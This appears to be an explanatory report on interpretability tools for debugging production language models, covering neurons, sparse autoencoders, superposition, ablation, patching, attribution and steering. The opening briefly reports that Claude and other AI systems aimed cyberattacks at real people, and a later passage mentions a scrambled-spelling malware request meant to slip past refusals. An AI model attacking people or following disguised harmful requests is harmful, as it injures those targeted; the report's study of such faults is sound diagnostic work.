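# Debugging and intervening in production language models whose computation is spread across many parts

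## Neurons, directions and the ways of intervening on them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions before putting them into production for customers to use. Some of their answers are wrong, biased or deceptive. Debugging a model means finding what inside it produces an unwanted behaviour and changing that without damaging everything else. Most of the tools come from mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out the computations a trained network performs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recently turned from explaining whole networks towards nearer-term safety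 work. That work includes tracing the causes of particular misbehaviour, after Claude and other AI systems had, among other things, aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems.

When ordinary invoicing software shows the wrong tax, a programmer can reproduce the error, trace it to the function that computes tax, find the line that uses last year's rate, and correct it. The variable for the tax rate holds only that rate, and the function that prints addresses never uses it, so the fix usually doesn't affect unrelated parts of the program.

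Reading a language model's source code hardly helps in debugging it. The code describes the same few matrix operations for every question, and whether the answer is good depends on billions of parameters set by training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process and need not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the exact arithmetic of every neuron but cannot tell from it why the model behaves as it does, so failures are hard to diagnose and fix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare understanding a model to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. This comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a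 compiled program still tends to keep each value in one place, while a language model's computation is spread across many parts.

### The residual stream and what adds to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. The numbers computed while the model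 processes a text are its activations. They change with every text, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens: at the word "it", a head might copy in information from "the dog" a few words back. The heads of a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output to the stream, so an engineer can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place. The MLP handles each token separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give a formula for its effect on the stream $h$ which, without a normalisation step and a constant, reads

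$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b)$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of parameters, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that lets positive numbers through and shrinks negative ones to almost nothing. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b)$ is the output of one hidden unit, which this report calls a neuron. Neuron $k$ computes a number $a_k$ and adds $a_k v_k$ to the stream, where $v_k$ is a fixed vector, one column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The text determines $a_k$ but doesn't change $v_k$, which is why *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In many newer models, including the one studied in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), $a_k$ is the product of two weighted sums, only one of which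 passes through the nonlinearity. In these models $a_k$ can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and when it is negative the neuron pushes the stream in the direction opposite to $v_k$.

### Coordinates and directions

The activations at any point in the model form a vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token or the outputs of all the neurons in one MLP. A coordinate is one entry of $x$. A direction is a unit vector $d$ with one weight for each coordinate. The readout is the weighted sum $d \cdot x$, which measures how far the activations point in that direction. Each coordinate is the readout of the direction with weight 1 on that entry and 0 on the rest.

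Individual coordinates deserve special attention in an MLP but not in the residual stream. If an engineer rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, though the entries in the stream and those matrices would be entirely different. Rotating an MLP's neurons would change what it computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that MLP neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that training has some incentive to align concepts with single neurons but may not do so.

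Some neurons do have one clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia family of open models that are active almost only on French text. They fixed such a neuron at zero and measured the loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a model with 70 million parameters, the loss rose by 8% on French and hardly rose on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%. So in a large model, changing even a neuron with one clear meaning may be a poor way to control behaviour.

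Many neurons have no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. The French neuron looks monosemantic, though Gurnee and colleagues stress that this is hard to prove, because a rare extra meaning could go unnoticed among billions of tokens.

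### Two meanings of "distributed"

Gurnee and colleagues also found a concept represented by a combination of neurons. Three neurons in one layer are all active on the phrase "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words appears. Each is polysemantic and responds even more strongly to some other inputs, so no single neuron reliably marks the phrase. But the sum of their outputs, which measures activity along one direction in the layer, separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers looked at.

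A computation can also be distributed in a second sense, across layers and parallel paths. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. If part C can get the information it needs from either A *or* B, switching off one changes nothing because the other still supplies it. An engineer who tests one part at a time will therefore find neither. If C needs both A *and* B, switching off either one breaks the answer, and an engineer can easily credit the whole behaviour to whichever part they tested first. Real transformers contain both arrangements, and some also show self-repair, in which later parts make up for one that an engineer has switched off.

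Either kind of spread can occur without the other. A concept might occupy one easily recognised neuron in each of ten layers, and a repair would have to change all ten. Or it might occupy a combination of five hundred neurons in the only layer that matters, in which case a repair would target one layer but need the right weight for each neuron. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence for both kinds of spread in language models and conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers. Engineers therefore have no obvious equivalent of a line of code to repair.

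### The superposition hypothesis and sparse autoencoders

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is possible because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though at most $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active concept slightly changes the readouts of concepts whose directions overlap with its own. If each concept is rare in text, two overlapping concepts seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small errors that remain.

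Neurons in a transformer certainly have to share the dimensions of the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. The 2022 experiments on superposition used far smaller networks, which had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, a network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues added that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real models.

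Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can arise without it. One simpler possibility, described in Neel Nanda's glossary of the field and cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, is that the concepts lie at right angles to one another, along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues found that training can also favour polysemantic neurons because they lower the loss. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts never occur together and each have a different correct next token. If the neuron is on for one context only, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it is on for two unrelated contexts, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training will favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. In 2026 the superposition hypothesis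 drew direct criticism, most sharply from Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, who thinks it was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons. But overlapping directions cause the same problem for an intervention, whatever made them overlap.

The main tool that grew out of the hypothesis is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f_i(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

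$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $d_i$ form the SAE's dictionary. Each one is a feature, which some papers call a latent, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on the given text. Training keeps both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the $f_i$ small, and the penalty on the sum makes most of the $f_i$ zero. Training uses no list of concepts. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards from the passages where it is active, so the label is a guess that needs checking. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors for training, and produced dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

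An SAE gives an engineer something closer to a named variable. The engineer can raise or lower $f_i$, decode the result, and run the rest of the model on it. But the reconstruction leaves things out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE made the model predict text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A fault could easily be in the part that the SAE fails to capture.

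### Switching off, swapping, adding and measuring

A neuron or feature can be active during a fault without contributing to it, so engineers test its role by changing it and watching the output. The simplest change is ablation, which overwrites an activation with zero or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Engineers can also ablate a direction by subtracting the activation's component along it: $x \leftarrow x - (d \cdot x)\,d$.

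Ablation removes everything the activation carried. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that a location should follow. Losing any of these may spoil the answer "Rome". Activation patching is more selective. In the version that *PatchLens* (2026) uses for teaching, the engineer runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and saves the activations. A run on "The Colosseum is in" gives the baseline answer, "Rome". The engineer then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark it was. What the test can detect depends on which prompt supplies the saved activations. Those from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where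 the model represents the language of the text, but not where it represents the landmark.

The direction of copying also matters. Patching from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching the opposite way tests whether the behaviour depends on that part. When either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer (an *or*), restoring one reveals its role, but removing one may not. When both parts are needed (an *and*), removal finds parts that restoration would miss. Patching one site at a time, in either direction, can still miss effects that arise from several sites together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates the size of this gap for idealised models whose effects follow cubic polynomials, with linear connections between the sites. Single-site patching cannot detect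 30% of the dimensions along which these models can differ when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

To put a number on a patch, engineers pick a score $M$, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If the patch changes an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, its effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Measuring $\Delta$ takes one run of the model per part, which is too slow for a model with millions of neurons. Attribution estimates it as $\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$, where the gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score changes with each entry of $a$. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for every part. But the estimate is linear, and the true response may curve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patch. The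 curvature there was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched part and almost uncorrelated with it, so an engineer can't tell from inspecting the part whether the estimate is wrong. Most of the errors may come from a few components. In the GPT-2 measurements of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of them. Attribution is therefore best used to draw up a shortlist, which the engineer then tests by patching.

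Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A probe is a small classifier, often of the form $p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$, that leaves the activations unchanged. Engineers train it on activations with known labels to predict, for example, whether a text is in French. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the model uses it requires ablation or patching.

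### Three concepts in two coordinates

A small example shows what overlap does to these operations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: France, law and cooking. Let their directions be unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_{\text{France}} = (1,\ 0), \quad d_{\text{law}} = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad d_{\text{cooking}} = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

Triangles like this were among the arrangements found in the trained toy networks of 2022. The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5, so one unit of any concept lowers the readouts of the other two by half a unit. If all three concepts are active at strength 1, the vectors sum to (0, 0), and the layer's state is the same as if none were active. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts are rarely active together.

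An engineer can steer the model toward France by adding 2 units of the France direction. This changes the three readouts by +2, −1 and −1, whatever the input text. The table gives the readouts before and after this and some other interventions.

| Situation | France | Law | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text, no intervention | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Legal text, first neuron set to zero | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
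| Legal text, second neuron set to zero | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Legal text, 2 units of France added | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Text about France, no intervention | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Text about France, law direction ablated | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

Ablating one neuron can have too little effect. With the first neuron set to zero, the readout for law is still three quarters of its original value, so behaviour that depends on law may hardly change. The same ablation also shifts the readouts for France and cooking, which the engineer did not want to change. Unintended changes like these are called off-target effects when they affect the model's behaviour.

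Zeroing a neuron can also mislead. On text about France, the first neuron carries the entire signal, and zeroing it takes all three readouts to zero. An engineer who tested only such texts would name it the France neuron and might delete it to fix a fault involving France, without learning that legal texts would also lose a quarter of their signal. Zeroing the second neuron on a legal text raises the cooking readout from −0.5 to 0.25. If later layers ignore negative readouts, as a ReLU would, they now receive a weak cooking signal from a text that never mentions food, where before they received none.

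Steering toward one concept can suppress others. On a legal text, adding 2 units of France lowers law from 1 to 0. On a text where no concept is active, the same addition lowers law and cooking from 0 to −1, but the ReLU discards both, so the intervention appears to have no side effects. The damage shows up only on texts where a neighbouring concept is active, so tests need to include such texts. Ablation can also affect other concepts, even when the exact direction is known. Ablating law on a text about France reduces France's readout by a quarter. In a model with thousands of dimensions, each overlap would be far smaller than 0.5, but each concept would have many more neighbours.

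Attribution is also wrong here. On a text about France, the law readout is negative, so its value and gradient after the ReLU are both 0. Attribution therefore estimates that patching in the activations of a legal text would have no effect on law, when it would actually raise law from 0 to 1.

The example so far involves only one layer. To see the effect of parallel paths, suppose a later layer adds law to the stream again at strength 1, and the model's answer changes only if the law readout falls below 0.5. On a legal text, the readout is now 2. If an engineer correctly and completely ablates the law direction after the earlier layer, the readout drops to 1 and the answer stays the same. The engineer may well conclude, wrongly, that the law direction doesn't affect the answer.

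## Which parts to inspect: single neurons or learned features

The engineer in the example above knew the directions for France, law and cooking in advance. In a real model, an engineer has to decide which parts to search before trying any intervention. The engineer can search the model's own neurons, or train a dictionary, such as an SAE, and search its features. After 2023, much of the field chose features, on the premise that single neurons mean too little to be worth inspecting. Several studies from 2026 dispute that premise.

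### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Anthropic (2023) introduced the SAE work of Bricken and colleagues by stating that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The evidence seemed to support this. A rater in that work scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata recalls that result alongside one from OpenAI in the same year. A project Cammarata had started there used a language model to explain neurons, and about 1.7% of them were interpretable by its most generous measure.

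Two other observations also made single neurons look hard to interpret. The representation of a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, so knowing what a neuron does in layer 10 would not help with layer 20. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, these observations, taken at face value, suggest that superposition makes individual neurons uninterpretable and that it is hard to relate neurons in different layers.

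### The cost of learned features

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, shows both what features offer and what they cost. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features' strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

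$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training reduces the squared error and penalises active features.

The researchers then drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. They fixed the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt, and added whatever the transcoder had missed as an error term. This makes the substitute's output exactly the same as the original model's, and makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier parts. Feature $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to feature $t$, where the weight $w_{s\to t}$ can be computed from the two features and the paths between them. The graph shows features, tokens, error terms and outputs as nodes, and these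 contributions as arrows.

The researchers gave the smaller of their two models, an 18-layer research model, the unfinished acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completed it with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features for writing "DAG". If the model wrote a wrong acronym, an engineer could look for the path that caused the error. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

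The first drawback is reconstruction error. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its normalised error was still 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, a dictionary of 10 million features reduced the error to about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced that model's MLPs with the transcoder, without error terms to correct it. They tested this version on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and its most likely next token matched the original's on half of them.

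Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so an engineer cannot trace anything back beyond them. This matters most on unusual inputs. When the researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace what had activated the refusal features because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. An engineer investigating why a disguised request got through would probably have the same problem.

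Features also depend on how the dictionary was trained. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. An engineer who wanted to suppress "during" would have to collect many narrow features by hand. Narrow features can also replace a general one on some inputs, so that a feature for American cities, for example, is not active on New York or Los Angeles. An engineer who ablated that feature, believing it covered all American cities, would miss those two.

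Even the apparent number of steps in a computation varies with the dictionary. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merges all seven into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the model really uses that loop, the merged graph misrepresents how the model works.

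The researchers tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. When they ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's ranking of the effects agreed fairly well with the measured ranking (a rank correlation of 0.72). They also made the same changes in the original and the substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors, but they were slightly worse at matching the direction of these effects and worse at matching their size.

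The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot show why an attention head moved a given piece of information. This limitation does not come from the dictionary. For example, Haiku answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified that option as correct.

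### Small circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons in place of features, and features did better on every measure. But they zeroed all neurons below a fixed activation level, which makes for a weak baseline. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the obvious comparison would have been to run the same gradient-based tracing on unmodified neurons.

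They did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or a whole clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. A circuit is a small set of neurons that might account for the behaviour, and two tests show whether it does.

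The first test, faithfulness, sets all neurons outside the circuit $C$ to their average values and measures how much of the score survives:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the score of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every neuron set to its average. If the intact model scores 4, the fully averaged model 0 and the circuit alone 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. The second test, completeness, sets the neurons *in* the circuit to their averages and leaves the others alone. The same formula should then give about 0. If it gives 0.5, the neurons outside the circuit can recover half the gap between the fully averaged and intact scores without it. This kind of backup misled the engineer with the law direction.

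Arora and colleagues chose each circuit by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and around 100 were enough to control the behaviour. The model has 458,752 neurons, although the researchers count the same neuron at two different tokens as two members of a circuit. The neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra part.

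Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the wrong coordinates. They took the MLP's output after multiplication by $W_{\text{out}}$ and treated each entry as a neuron. But those entries are coordinates of the residual stream, where there is no reason to single out any one coordinate. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' actual outputs, their circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

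The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two sets of activations, which took ten backward passes here. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinearities with linear functions that match them on the given input and needs only one backward pass. They used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested every circuit on the original model. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so tracing through neurons does not solve the multiple-choice problem.

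Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and the sentences follow four templates. A fault in a production model is likely to be much messier. Still, the result removes one argument for training a dictionary first. Neurons have no reconstruction error, because together they are the MLP's computation, and an engineer can inspect them as soon as the model exists. The main difficulty is understanding them. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

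### How many neurons have one job

In an essay, Cammarata goes further than Arora and colleagues and claims that most neurons can be understood individually. Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

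The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. For example, one pole is strongly active on text about the Titanic and weakly active on text about other voyages and steam engines. It has one job if the weak activations are ignored, but counting them could make that job broader or perhaps give it three. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentage as a rough guide.

According to the essay, these mixtures arise because neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination might look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Cammarata also retrained versions of InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had once seemed almost entirely unreadable. With later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to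 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, one neuron would detect cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars.

That is evidence against superposition as the explanation for the image model's messy neurons, but it does not settle what happens in language models. Africa (2026), summarizing the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, calls it a working hypothesis. He describes its most optimistic version, in which studying neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, as highly speculative. A neuron with many related uses can also be a nuisance for an engineer. If it responds to several models of car, a patch meant for one would affect all the others.

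Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested some of these ideas more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every run of the model raised the loss by 2.9%. They also found that most of a neuron's influence comes when its activation is in its top or bottom 3%.

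They then sorted each neuron's strong activations into modes by which earlier parts of the model drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado, described in the appendix, that had a rare second mode for tornadoes. An engineer who deleted this neuron could easily fail to test the model on text about tornadoes.

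Research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions could be used to predict the neuron's activity. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison, since random text seldom mentions a topic as specific as the Titanic. In a harder test, the researchers ablated the neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

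Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, focused more on what neurons add to the residual stream than on what activates them. For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automatic description of when it is active did not mention the name.

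A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. A neuron could still add one concept in legal texts and another in recipes, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. But it suggests that an engineer can usually identify what a neuron contributes to a particular wrong answer.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers the worry that layers represent concepts differently. If a fault involves neurons in layers 12 and 20, the engineer can read both with the same tool and recognise that they add the same thing.

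All these results depend on the texts used in the experiments. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate *unexpected* behaviour, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, rare tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The scrambled malware request shows that this concern is justified, at least for features. On such inputs, a neuron's description may also fail, but its activation and output vector are still exact.

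### How many neurons a model needs at once

Goodfire's 92.2% figure gives the impression that only a handful of the model's neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked whether this holds in other models. It measured how many of the most active neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, so every token passes through the whole MLP.

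In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
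| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but left alone a shared expert that handles every token. Counting the shared expert as well, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all of them compete in one ranking, it needs 12% to stay within the budget. That is still sparse, though less so than 7.8%.

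The router may partly explain why expert neurons look selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The study does not include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

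Two hundred neurons suffice for one experiment and 286,000 for another because the experiments test different things. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that distinguish "is" from "are", and they left the others at their average values, which preserved whatever those neurons contribute to every sentence. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions of every next token in ordinary text, with all the others set to zero. An engineer with a specific fault is closer to the first situation, provided there is a good contrast between prompts where the fault occurs and similar prompts where it doesn't.

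Neither study shows that the weak activations are safe to ignore. A fault may be rare, and rare behaviour barely affects an average over ordinary text. If one text in a thousand triggers the fault, and removing the weak activations doubles the loss on those texts, the average loss would rise by only about 0.1%, well within a budget of 2.9%. To rule out the weak activations as the cause, an engineer would have to ablate them on texts that trigger the fault.

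### Readable neurons and neurons worth changing

Changing a neuron with a clear meaning may not fix anything, as a second experiment by Arora and colleagues shows. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. They used attribution to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

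They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state, as expected from its label. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer. The "state" group could not, and an engineer reading the circuit would have had no reason to suspect this, because its neurons have sensible labels and had scored high on attribution.

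A single neuron in the "say a capital" group, automatically described as the word "is" when referring to state capitals, had more effect than the whole "state" group. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value on 50 similar questions. In most of them, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

The neuron that adds "John" has a readable output and contributes to the right answer, but an engineer who ablated it to stop the model from naming John the Ripper would also weaken the answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that, on many factual questions, changing one neuron is not enough to make the answer wrong.

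Pushing on a neuron can also change a model's behaviour dramatically even if that neuron didn't cause the original behaviour. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, published anonymously by Neuron Persona Library, describes adding the output vector of each of a small open model's 442,368 neurons to the residual stream, once in each direction, and asking the model "Who are you?". The model normally introduces itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, but with neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

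At full strength, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as the residual stream, far more than one of the layer's 12,288 neurons would normally contribute. So if Qwen3-8B told a customer that it was a virus, this experiment would not show that neuron 271 was the cause. The experiment also used only one prompt, and another language model labelled the replies, but no human checked its labels. When the added vector was large, about a third of replies changed when only the other prompts in the same batch were different.

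The strength of an intervention can even change which behaviour it produces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. These vectors were found by deliberate search, so they do not show that ordinary neurons or features behave this way. But they show that a label given to a direction at one strength may be wrong at another, which is a reason to test an intervention at the strength an engineer intends to use.

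With these cautions, neurons have done well in practical tests. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatically generated description and what its output vector adds. Neither method required task-specific training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore probably the better detector when a company already has labelled examples of a fault, and neurons are more useful for a new fault with few known examples.

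Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods, so an engineer can make a first attempt without collecting a training set. However, a neuron that can be used to steer a behaviour does not necessarily cause that behaviour when the model runs without steering.

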